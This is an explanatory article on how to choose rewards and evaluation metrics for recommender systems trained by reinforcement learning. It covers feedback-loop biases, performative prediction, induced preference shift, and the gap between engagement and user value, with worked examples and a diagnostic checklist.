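# Choosing Performance Metrics for Recommender Systems Trained by Reinforcement Learning

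## What a reinforcement-learning recommender is and where its metrics enter

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse, such as videos on a home page, songs in a stream or products in a shop. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical score for it, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. YouTube, Spotify and Pinterest have each used reinforcement learning for some of their recommendations.

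The company building the recommender has to define the reward it is trained to maximize, then decide whether the result is good enough to release to every user. The second decision usually relies on other measurements. These measurements are performance metrics, and they often disagree. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024), which uses the short-video platform ShareChat as its example, lists patterns that an experiment there might produce, such as fewer but longer sessions, or more views but fewer engagements. Whether either counts as an improvement depends on which metric the company trusts, and for what purpose.

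### From predicting ratings to choosing actions

Users of early recommenders rated films or books, and the software predicted the missing ratings, often by collaborative filtering, which fills one user's gaps from the ratings of users with similar taste. Platforms then found more plentiful behavioural data in clicks, scrolls and dwell time (the time a user spends on an item after opening it), and the software began to predict clicks. Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023), in *Taking the Person Seriously*, call these two stages "Ask the person" and "Surveil the user".

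In both stages the software makes a prediction that engineers can check against a record. They scored these predictions with measures such as precision (the share of recommended items that the user liked) and recall (the share of liked items that were recommended), and assumed that better scores would bring better business results.

A reinforcement-learning recommender has to choose which item to show, taking into account everything that showing it will lead to. Logs don't contain the right choice, because they record the user's response only to the item the platform showed. The recommender has to learn from scores for the items it tried, so what it learns depends heavily on how people define the score.

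*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a music stream in reinforcement-learning terms. The state is the information the agent has about the user at this moment, here the listening history. The action is the next track. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing, which assigns each track in the catalogue a probability given the state. The user's response determines the reward, which is 1 for a like plus a tenth of the fraction of the track that the user heard, so a liked track played to the end earns 1.1 and an unliked track abandoned halfway earns 0.05. The track and the response then join the history, which becomes the next state. Tracks that users search for also enter the history, but they do not count as actions because the policy did not choose them.

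The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, write the return from step $t$ as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Take three tracks in a row: one liked and heard through, one skipped at once, one liked and heard through. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value Matveev and colleagues use, the return is $1.1 + 0 + 0.81 \times 1.1 = 1.991$. With $\gamma = 0$ it is 1.1, because only the first track counts. Users are unpredictable, so in practice the agent maximises the expected return, the average over the ways a session might go.

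### Bandits and sequential agents

Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives a contextual bandit, a simpler learner that chooses an action based on the user's context and counts only the immediate reward. It also assumes that the next context does not depend on the action just taken. A full sequential agent drops that assumption. Its actions change the state, and they are evaluated by later rewards as well as the immediate one.

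In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) found that the podcasts a Spotify user is most likely to try once are often not the ones the user will stick with. A bandit rewarded for first listens will therefore favour the wrong shows. Their system instead estimates a Q-function, the long-run reward to expect if the app recommends a given show now and then continues with its existing policy. In one A/B test, a live trial that splits users at random between the current system and a changed one, listening time attributable to recommendations rose by 81% for affected users over 60 days. That figure covers only listening that Spotify could trace to recommendations, so total listening may have grown much less, though a larger test did find significant gains across the whole app.

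A sequential agent is also much harder to train, because one recommendation is a tiny part of two months of use and variation in the user's own behaviour obscures its effect. Maystre and colleagues addressed this by modelling each user's habit with each show separately. In illustrative offline experiments, this method needed up to 120,000 times less data than generic methods.

Most large platforms divide the work into stages, and the two kinds of learner appear in different stages. A retrieval stage narrows millions of items to a short list of candidates. A ranking model then predicts how likely the user is to click, save or share each candidate, and a final layer combines these predictions into one score. YouTube's agent, described below, is a sequential learner in the retrieval stage. Pinterest uses a bandit in the final layer to adjust how much each prediction counts. *Calibrated Recommendations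 with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a bandit at Spotify that sets the mix of content types, such as music and podcasts.

The phrase "trained by reinforcement learning" is not very informative unless the reader also knows which component learns and what its reward counts. Matveev and colleagues point out that two deployed systems with this label, OneRec and OxygenREC, in effect learn to agree with a separate ranking model and do not optimise long-term reward.

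### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known early deployment, at YouTube. The system's actions were millions of videos, and its state was a list of numbers summarising the user, which a neural network updated after each interaction. REINFORCE, the learning method, raises the probability of each past action in proportion to the return that followed it. A video that the user did not click received a reward of zero, while other rewards reflected various user activities. The return was the sum of these rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so a video could get credit for what someone watched later the same day, but not for whether that person was still using YouTube a month later.

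Chen and colleagues could not let the agent experiment freely, so it learned from logs that other recommenders had generated. Those recommenders, whose combined behaviour is called the logging policy, had shown some videos far more often than others. In a small simulation of this problem, ten items have rewards of 1 to 10, and the logging policy shows the worst item most often (10 times in 55) and the best least often (once in 55). A learner that ignores this uneven exposure ends up recommending each item with probability proportional to its reward times its past exposure. It recommends items 5 and 6 most often, at about 14% each, and the best item less than 5% of the time. Weighting each logged example by the new policy's probability of that action divided by the logging policy's corrects for the uneven exposure, and the learner then finds item 10, the best one.

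In live tests, the authors focused on ViewTime, the time users spent watching. Adding this correction did not significantly change ViewTime but increased the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, which they took as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. They then adapted the method to a page that shows several videos at once. ViewTime rose by 0.85% while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%, which they also considered an improvement. Both interpretations may be right, but they rely on different metrics, and if viewing more videos means more enjoyment, the second change slightly reduced enjoyment. The old and new models in each test also shared a reward function, so the tests compared learning methods and could not show whether YouTube was rewarding the right thing.

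### The four jobs a metric can do

The different uses of a metric are unusually easy to see in a recent system at Pinterest. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) describes a bandit that picks one of 49 pairs of weights for the final scoring layer for each home-feed request.

The agent's reward has two parts: whether the request led to at least one save, and whether it led to at least one view of a Pin (Pinterest's word for an item) in a related-Pin context. A single setting determines the balance between them. The agent learns only from these outcomes.

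The team needed a proxy metric, a quick or easy measurement that stands in for the outcome they cared about, to compare candidate policies before exposing users to them. They used a week of stored, randomised traffic to estimate saves and related-Pin views for 25 settings, then sent three of the resulting policies to a live test.

There they also tracked successful sessions, meaning visits with at least one key positive action, which Pinterest treats as a core metric. This comes closest to a north-star metric, the slow outcome an operator would ideally use to decide launches. The fit is imperfect because a two-week count of active visits is itself a proxy for whether people are glad they use Pinterest.

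Guardrail metrics are measurements that must not get worse, however the reward changes. Pinterest, for example, tracked negative feedback and how long the feed took to load.

The live results show why the jobs need separate names. The policy that favoured saves most raised them by 2.26%, while successful sessions changed by −0.09%. The policy that favoured saves least raised them by only 0.66%, while successful sessions rose by 0.13%. Zhou and colleagues describe sessions as not degrading under any of the three policies, so the −0.09% is not evidence of harm. But the policy with more than three times the gain in saves showed no gain in successful sessions, the core metric. Forecasts from the logs had matched the live change in saves very well, but their accuracy in predicting the reward did not establish whether saves were worth pursuing.

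Recommender teams use proxies because the north-star metric can be slow to measure and noisy. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Impatient Bandits*, note that the full reward for a recommendation may take several weeks to arrive. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) examines 262 experiments on one consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers in each group. It computes each metric's reliability, which is the share of the variation in measured effects between experiments that reflects real differences between them. Reliability was 0.104 for the north-star metric, short-term profit, and 0.759 for the median proxy. Even with groups that large, nearly 90% of the variation in measured effects on short-term profit was noise, though other platforms may have less noisy north-star metrics.

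Companies therefore often use proxy metrics to decide what to launch, then check afterwards how well those decisions served the north-star metric. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) estimates the total north-star gain Netflix would have seen under a given launch rule, such as always launching the version with the largest statistically significant gain on a particular proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) proposes weighting the two metrics together, with less weight on the proxy when the experiment is more likely to detect a real effect on the north star.

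Guardrails vary in strictness. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives an example from Spotify in which music minutes are the success metric and podcast minutes are the guardrail, so that a gain in music listening cannot hide a loss in podcast listening. The industrial system in *AgentX* (2026) is looser: a breach sends the change to human review, and a large enough gain can still excuse moderate damage. In either form, a guardrail applies to the launch decision. Unless someone also writes it into the reward, the agent learns nothing from it and will keep producing policies that breach it.

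### Why the reward needs the strictest scrutiny

An error in a metric can be harmless in a report but damaging in a reward, because averaging dilutes the error while optimisation favours the items that the metric overrates most. Suppose 10% of the users who see an ordinary video click on it, but one video in a hundred has a layout that draws accidental taps and so registers 20%. If all videos get equal exposure, the weekly report shows a click rate of 10.1% instead of 10%, a negligible difference. An agent rewarded for clicks, however, will learn to show the videos with accidental taps as often as it can, because they earn the most reward.

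Greene and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Designers choose a reward that correlates well, but imperfectly, with their goal, and a capable agent can exploit the mismatch. They add that the speed and closed loop of these systems break the usual statistical assumptions of machine learning, which makes the resulting behaviour depend more closely on the choice of metric.

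Greene and colleagues argue that, in engineering terms, the recommender has become a controller and the user the thing it controls. On a platform, users are the environment in the reinforcement-learning sense, and personalisation means steering them towards behaviour that yields higher reward. Greene and colleagues fear for users' autonomy because much of this steering works through responses that users never consciously give.

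The account fits a bandit like Pinterest's less well than some other systems. Such a bandit optimizes only for the current request and has no representation of how a user might change, so it cannot plan to change anyone. Greene and colleagues also base many of the dangers they list on what agents could learn, and offer few measurements of what deployed agents have done. Their description of the mechanism still holds. A controller pushes its environment towards a target, and in a recommender that target is the reward.

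Even a simple example shows how much this matters. An app shows each user one video a day and has only two to choose from.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the user clicks | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share of clickers who are satisfied | 40% | 80% |
| Probability that the user returns next day | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If the reward is a click, video A has the higher expected reward, 0.30 against 0.20 for video B. If the reward is a click that leaves the user satisfied, B has the higher expected reward, $0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.16$ against $0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.12$ for A. A flawless learning algorithm would therefore show everyone A under the first reward and B under the second, even though the users and videos are the same.

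## Find out how the closed loop distorts the data

The comparison of videos A and B treated their click and return rates as known. A real platform has to estimate these rates from its logs, which its own recommender has already influenced. Each round of recommendations produces the data for the next round of training and evaluation. This closed loop breaks an assumption behind most standard ways of checking a machine-learning system.

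### What the i.i.d. assumption provides

Classical machine learning treats data points as independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. All the points come from one fixed distribution and no point affects another, so the probability of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of its points:

$$p(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i)$$

Under this assumption, engineers can set aside part of the data, train on the rest, and use the error on the held-out part to predict the error in use. If a model gets 80% of 10,000 held-out points right, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, so its accuracy in use should be within about a point of 80%. Krauth (2022) says in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* that most recommender researchers rely on fixed held-out tests because experiments on live platforms are expensive and outsiders rarely get access to the data.

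Data from a recommender have a different structure. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, write the probability of a record of interactions as a product in which each step $t$ contributes

$$p(s_t \mid h_{t-1}) \; \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, h_{t-1}) \; p(r_t \mid h_{t-1}, s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the user's state, $a_t$ the recommended item, $r_t$ the reward and $h_{t-1}$ everything that happened before. The middle term is the policy, so a new policy means a new distribution of data. The history appears in every term, so no step is independent of the earlier ones. The outer terms describe the user, whose state and reactions may depend on past recommendations.

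### Outcomes that the log never records

A log contains a user's response only to items that the policy showed. In the YouTube simulation described earlier, uneven exposure misled the learner even though every item appeared at least once. A learner can also stop showing an item altogether, and then no later data can correct its estimate for that item.

Take two new videos that are equally good, each clicked with probability 0.25. The app shows each one four times, and from then on always shows the one with the higher observed click rate. The probability that a video gets no clicks in four showings is $0.75^4 \approx 0.316$, so the probability that this happens to exactly one of the two is

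$$2 \times 0.316 \times 0.684 \approx 0.43$$

In those runs the unlucky video has an observed click rate of zero. The other video has at least one click, so its rate can never fall to zero, and the app never shows the unlucky one again. After a million views, the log has a click rate of about 25% for one video and 0% for the other. More data won't help, because all of it comes from the video the app keeps showing. The 43% includes only the runs that are already settled after eight showings. When both videos got clicks, the app can still abandon one of them later.

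### Why plain averages go wrong

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this asymmetry is general under two conditions. A better record must never make an option less likely to be chosen, and the record of an option that loses out must not affect which of the others wins. The expected average of every option, even the best, is then at or below its true value. An option with a lucky start is shown more often, which pulls its average back down towards the truth, while an option with an unlucky start is rarely shown again and stays underrated.

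Their smallest example has two options. The learner tries each once, then gives a third trial to the one with more clicks, or to the first option if they tie. If both have a true click rate of 25%, the expected observed rates are 22.7% for the first option and 18.0% for the second.

The error can also be upward. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) points out that Nie and colleagues analysed a fixed option at a fixed time, whereas analysts often pick the option or the stopping time after looking at the data, and both habits push averages up. In the two-video example, the leader after four showings each has an expected observed rate of about 37%, against a true rate of 25%. A report on "our best new videos" will therefore tend to overstate their appeal, while the same log understates the appeal of the videos the app dropped.

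Confidence intervals are also too narrow if they treat events from the same user as independent, because those events resemble each other. Suppose a log holds 10,000 plays, 100 from each of 100 users, and the correlation between plays by the same user is 0.1. The variance of the average is then $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$ times what the i.i.d. formula gives. The average is only as precise as one from about 920 independent plays, and the correct interval is 3.3 times as wide. Users also influence one another, for instance through popularity counts, which causes a separate problem in live experiments.

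### What exploration costs and repairs

The standard remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing an item that does not currently look best. If the app picks one of the two videos at random for 10% of views, the shut-out video gets at least 50 showings in every 1,000 views, and the chance that all 50 produce no click is less than one in a million.

Exploration loses no clicks in that example because the videos are equally good. If one video's true click rate were 0.35 instead, random picks would still send 5% of views to the worse video after the app had found the better one, losing 5 clicks per 1,000 views. Without exploration, in 12% of runs the better video gets no clicks in its first four showings while the other gets at least one. Each of those runs permanently loses 100 clicks per 1,000 views, which averages 12 per 1,000 across all runs. Exploration therefore loses less than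 half as many clicks here as going without it. With a smaller gap in quality, more options or a short-lived catalogue, exploration might lose more clicks than it gains.

Random showings also produce usable data if the team analyses them separately. An average over the random showings alone is unbiased, but the theorem of Nie and colleagues still applies to the average over all showings, since most of those still depend on past results. More efficient exploration gives up some of this benefit. Nie and colleagues simulated an upper-confidence-bound rule, which favours options with few trials. The bias for the best option soon disappeared, whereas under a purely greedy rule it levelled off without reaching zero. The weaker options stayed underrated under both rules.

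Gazi and colleagues note that poor recommendations can burden people or cause them to stop using a system, which also limits how much data a team can collect through exploration.

### Training on one logged choice

Many teams run reinforcement learning on stored logs to avoid experimenting on users. The agent may propose items whose outcomes are not in the log, so the training method has to assume what those outcomes would have been. A common assumption is that an item the user did not choose next was a wrong answer.

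*Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures what this does to generative recommenders, which are language models that write out a code for the user's next item. Engineers usually train such a model to imitate logged choices, then improve it by reinforcement learning. In the version studied, the model proposes 16 items for each user history. If the logged next item is among them, that item receives a positive score and the other 15 receive negative ones. If it is not, the example contributes no reward signal.

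The authors trained models on five sets of Amazon review data with 3,459 to 18,357 items each, and repeated the reinforcement learning three times per dataset. They then ranked the whole catalogue for each test user and recorded how often the user's actual next item came in the top $K$. These are the averages for office products:

| Share of users whose next item is in the top… | 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
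|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13.4% | 16.0% | 25.7% | 52.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 14.1% | 16.4% | 24.2% | 47.7% |
| With the authors' remedy | 14.4% | 16.9% | 26.3% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning improved the top of the list but made the rest worse. This matters because many platforms use such a model for retrieval and pass hundreds of its candidates to a separate ranker, so they need the lower part of the list too. The loss was by far the largest on the office products dataset. On the other four, the share in the top 500 fell by 0.04 to 1.5 points.

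The loss arises because the 16 scores add up to zero, so the fifteen unchosen items together lose what the logged item gains. If the penalties were equal, an item would break even only if it were the logged choice in one of every 16 scored groups that include it. An item that 5% of similar users choose next would lose more than it gained, although in a catalogue of 3,459 items a 5% chance is more than 170 times what a random pick would achieve. Because one network serves all users, the penalty also affects recommendations to people who would have chosen the item.

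Controlled tests support this explanation. Removing the penalties eliminated the loss, but also the gain at the top. Keeping only the penalties lowered the share in the top 500 by 19 to 21 points. The paper's remedy adds a term to the training objective that preserves the earlier model's ordering of some items outside the 16 proposals. This brought recall back to roughly its earlier level on all five datasets.

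This study used fixed logs, so it isolates the effect of missing outcomes from any effect of feedback. On a live platform, the loss could compound because an item that drops out of the candidate list also drops out of the next log.

### When the model changes what it predicts

So far the videos' click rates have stayed put while the log misrepresented them. Recommendations can also change the rates themselves. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a formal account of predictions that influence their own outcomes. A model has parameters $\theta$, and putting it into use produces data with a distribution $D(\theta)$. The loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures the model's error on a data point $Z$. Its performative risk is its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

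$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

In the i.i.d. setting $D$ is fixed, so changing $\theta$ changes only the predictions. In a closed loop it also changes the data, so "the best model" can mean two things. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model when each is judged on the data it produces.

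One of their examples, a biased coin, can be restated for an app that recommends documentaries. Without recommendations, 60% of users who lean towards documentaries would watch one, as would 40% of users who lean away from them. The app predicts $50\% + \theta$ for the first group and $50\% - \theta$ for the second, and promotes documentaries accordingly. This promotion moves each group's actual viewing rate by $0.2\,\theta$ in the predicted direction.

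A model fitted to the original data has $\theta = 0.1$. Retraining gives 0.12, then 0.124, and settles at the stable value, 0.125. The app then predicts that 62.5% of the first group will watch, and 62.5% do. At the optimal value, about 0.167, the app predicts 66.7% but only 63.3% watch. The optimal model's average squared error is still slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344), because pushing the two groups further apart makes each user's behaviour easier to predict.

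A held-out test would not reveal this, because the stable model by definition beats the optimal one on data collected under the stable model. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. The example already rewards making users more predictable, whether or not they benefit, and a sequential agent may learn to choose actions because they earn such rewards.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

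- The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex: it curves upwards at least at rate $\gamma$ as the parameters change, so it has one clear minimum.
- The loss is $\beta$-smooth: its slope changes at most at rate $\beta$ as the parameters or the data change.
- The data respond weakly enough to the model. If the parameters move by some distance, the distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance, and $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$.

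Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the initial distance. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

A simplified version of a case from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), with $\beta = \gamma$, illustrates the threshold. Let $\theta$ be the app's estimate of a user's interest in a topic, and suppose the app then observes an interest of $1 + \varepsilon\theta$, because more exposure creates more interest. Each retraining sets the estimate equal to the observed interest. If the estimate starts at zero and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the next estimates are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and they approach 2. If $\varepsilon = 1.2$, they are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they grow without limit, while every retraining makes it look as if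 the app had underestimated the user's interest.

Retraining can also converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when $\varepsilon$ is small relative to $\gamma$ and the loss is not too sensitive to the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where, for any $\varepsilon$ between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to the model with the highest possible performative risk.

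The guarantee does not cover most large recommenders, because they use neural networks, whose losses are not strongly convex. The basic theory also assumes that a model produces the same data no matter when the platform deploys it, which excludes users whose tastes depend on what they saw last month.

### Users with a memory

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a model of such users. Lists of numbers (vectors) of length 1 represent the user's preferences $p_t$ and each item $q$, and their inner product $p_t^\top q$, between −1 and 1, measures how much the user likes the item. After each recommendation the preferences shift to

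$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q)\,q$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of change. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. Suppose an app keeps recommending one item that a user likes only slightly, at 0.2, with $\eta = 0.1$. By the authors' formula, the user's liking for it rises to 0.47 after 10 recommendations, 0.81 after 20 and 0.96 after 30.

Any item that the user likes at all would eventually become a favourite if the app kept recommending it, so Dean and Morgenstern call maximising ratings an almost trivial goal in this setting. An engineer watching the ratings rise would probably conclude that the app was learning the user's taste, when its repeated recommendations had changed that taste. A change in users' preferences caused by the recommendations themselves is called induced preference shift. They also design a policy that keeps preferences roughly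 where they started, provided that the catalogue is varied enough. Their model leaves out boredom, which would make repeated items less appealing, so it shows that this shift could happen but does not estimate how often it does.

Some of these changes are hard to undo. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) models a user whose choices depend on the mix of everything they have consumed so far. After 1,000 videos of one kind, the user would have to watch 1,000 of other kinds to bring that kind's share down to half. Agarwal and Brown prove that learning how a user would behave after very different histories can take exponentially many rounds, and that matching the best fixed way of choosing menus may require an early, irreversible commitment. Learning becomes feasible if users always have some chance of picking any item on the menu, their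 preferences follow a regular enough pattern, and the recommender keeps their consumption diverse. Exploring from the start therefore works better than exploring later to undo the changes.

### Simulations of the whole loop

These mechanisms operate together on a real platform, where nobody can observe what users would have done otherwise. Simulations can supply that comparison. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) describe the best-known one in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They simulated communities of 100 users, added ten new items at each time step, and averaged the results over ten random repetitions. Each item had a fixed value to each user, and users chose items based on both the value they could foresee and the item's position in the list. For a user to choose the tenth item over the first, it had to look more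 than six times as valuable.

The authors compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew every user's true values. In one condition, they trained the recommenders once, after 50 rounds without them, and observed the next 50 rounds. In the other, they retrained the recommenders every round from round 11 to round 100. They measured the similarity between two users' choices with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose.

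After a single training, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the effect faded. With repeated retraining, all four recommenders made users more alike than the ideal system did, and the gap kept growing without any matching gain in value to users. Users who got the least value generally showed the most homogenisation. Users' tastes never changed in this simulation, so the feedback between exposure and training data was enough to cause the homogenisation without any induced preference shift.

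*Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022) adds that a greedy recommender can make an item's popularity unstable, much as early luck decided what happened to the two videos. In the paper's simulation, mixing in some random recommendations improved both stability and accuracy.

The conclusion also depends on when researchers measure. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated Amazon purchases and reported that the loop made each person's purchases more diverse while demand across all users became more concentrated. The same group's follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), used data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. At the end of a run, simulated users who followed recommendations more often tended to have more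 diverse consumption. But when the researchers kept the rate of following recommendations fixed and tracked users over time, individual diversity fell with every recommender in both datasets.

The recommenders may not have caused all of that decline. How often simulated users followed recommendations mainly affected the level of diversity, not its downward trend. When users chose for themselves, 80% of their options were popular items or items from their own history, which could narrow their consumption even without recommendations.

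### When retraining and random traffic are enough

An engineer might object that platforms already handle these problems. They retrain often, so the model never falls far behind changes in user behavior, and they can reserve some traffic for random recommendations. If both work, the i.i.d. assumption may be a good enough approximation.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) gives this some theoretical support. It considers the case where only part of the data responds to the model. If that part is half of the data, the data-generating process can be twice as sensitive to the model before the convergence guarantee fails. Outside changes, such as a new season or a news event, still move the stable point, so the model has to keep following it.

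But retraining serves a different purpose from random traffic. It makes a model consistent with the data the model produces, but it cannot supply outcomes missing from those data. The app with two videos could retrain every minute and still never show the unlucky one. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, homogenisation persisted and grew in the frequent-retraining condition.

Random traffic supplies missing outcomes, but less effectively as the number of options grows. Pinterest's bandit chooses among 49 pairs of weights and learns from what happens within one request, so a week of randomised traffic covers every option many times. By contrast, a platform with a million videos that makes 100 million recommendations a day and randomises 1% of them shows each video at random once a day on average. Estimating a 5% click rate to within a percentage point takes about 1,900 showings, which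 would take more than five years at that rate. Real systems do better by pooling similar videos or randomising within a shortlist, but pooling relies on a model of similarity, and a shortlist excludes any video that retrieval has already dropped.

Delayed outcomes make the problem harder. Showing users a random item in an ordinary session measures how they react to that item, but gives little evidence of how they would behave over a month under a different policy. These users have also spent the rest of their time with the current recommender, which may already have shaped their tastes.

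The engineer is therefore right about systems with few options, quick outcomes and users who change slowly compared with the retraining schedule, as long as the team evaluates on the random data separately. A bandit that tunes a handful of settings can meet those conditions, but a sequential agent that chooses from millions of items to improve next month's retention does not.

### A checklist for a given system

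| Possible distortion | What to do | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Missing outcomes | Count showings per item, and log the probability with which the policy chose each item it showed | Many items have almost no showings and almost no chance of getting any |
| Lock-in | Give random showings to a sample of items that the policy has dropped | Their click rates are well above their recorded rates |
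| Biased averages | Compare each item's average on random traffic with its average on all traffic | The two differ by more than chance allows, especially for the highest- and lowest-rated items |
| Overconfident intervals | Recompute intervals by resampling whole users instead of single events | The intervals become several times wider |
| Unchosen items treated as wrong | Measure recall at the depth that the next stage uses, before and after reinforcement learning | Accuracy improves in the top ten and falls in the top few hundred |
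| Unstable retraining | Compare the recommendations of successive model versions on a fixed set of user histories | The differences grow or alternate, with no outside event to explain them |
| Induced preference shift | Keep a random group of users on a different policy for months, then show both groups the same random items | The groups now prefer different things |

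## Decide what the metric should stand for

Even a log without these distortions would record only what users did. A team could know how often each person would click, watch and return under every possible policy and still not know which policy to prefer. Someone has to decide what counts as a good outcome for the app's users before the team can build a reward.

A recommender's metric can stand for any of five things, each with serious defenders: engagement, satisfaction as users report it, the preferences users endorse on reflection, well-being, or control over one's own feed. These can conflict even for one user on one evening. Suppose a man watches football clips for an hour each night and rates most of them highly when the app asks. Last week he told the app he wanted fewer clips and more Spanish lessons, and he has been sleeping badly. An app optimized for engagement or satisfaction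 will show him clips. If it is optimized for what he endorses on reflection, it will show him lessons, and if it is optimized for his well-being, it may end the feed at eleven o'clock. An app optimized for his control will follow last week's instruction until he changes it, whether or not that is good for him.

### Engagement as revealed preference

Revealed preference is the economic idea that people's choices show what they want. Applied to a recommender, it implies that people watch what they value, so more watching means more value. The YouTube researchers reasoned this way when they took extra video views as a sign of enjoyment.

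This target needs no new measurement, because the platform already logs clicks, viewing time and visits for every user. Its defenders can also point out that people often describe their own tastes poorly, and that a company needs some justification for overriding its users' choices.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that people often choose things they do not want. When a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips, the host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants a refill or hopes the host will move the bowl. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, whereas critics of platforms usually blame the profit motive. Such a platform can still harm its users, because it infers what makes them happy from their behaviour.

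### How a longer session can be worth less

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, two selves share one user. The reflective self looks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. The impulsive self only reacts to the item on the screen. The user consumes items one at a time, and four quantities describe the situation:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
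- $W$ is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The authors call this quality moreishness.

A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each item brings a net gain of $\bar v - W$. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user leaves only when an item fails to catch the impulsive self. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. Each of them costs $W$ and gives nothing back. Adding the phases gives the expected value of a session, $S$, and its expected length, $T$:

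$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected value of a session is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

In the two formulas, a higher moreishness $p$ lengthens the session and lowers its value. With $W = 1$, $\bar v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, the reflective self wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. For these values, the third column below shows what happens as the platform picks more moreish items of the same quality. In the last column, more moreish items are also better, with $\bar v = 1.5 + 0.4p$.

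| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Value, same quality | Value, quality rises with $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.85 | 15.7 | below 0, so the user quits | 2.7 |

If quality is constant, engagement rises steadily until $p$ passes about 0.83, and then the user abandons the app, so sessions are longest just before the platform loses the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the level of $p$ with the highest engagement gives the user exactly zero value. If quality rises with $p$, a little moreishness is good for the user, and value peaks at $p = 0.5$. Engagement keeps growing well past that point, until the value of a session reaches zero at about $p = 0.9$.

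Now suppose average session length rises from 10 items to 14 in an A/B test. One explanation is that $p$ rose from 0 to 0.8, which would cut the value of a session from 5 to 1. Another is that the new items held the reflective self's interest for longer, so $q$ rose from 0.9 to about 0.93 while $p$ stayed at zero, which would raise the value from 5 to 7. Average session length is the same in both cases, so a larger test would estimate it more precisely without showing whether the value rose or fell.

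Return visits are better evidence of value than session length, because the reflective self controls them. In the model, though, a user returns whenever a session is worth more than nothing, so a user who gets 1 from each session is as loyal as one who gets 5. Real users have different alternatives, so some would leave as the value fell, but retention still mostly shows when an app has become worse than nothing for some users.

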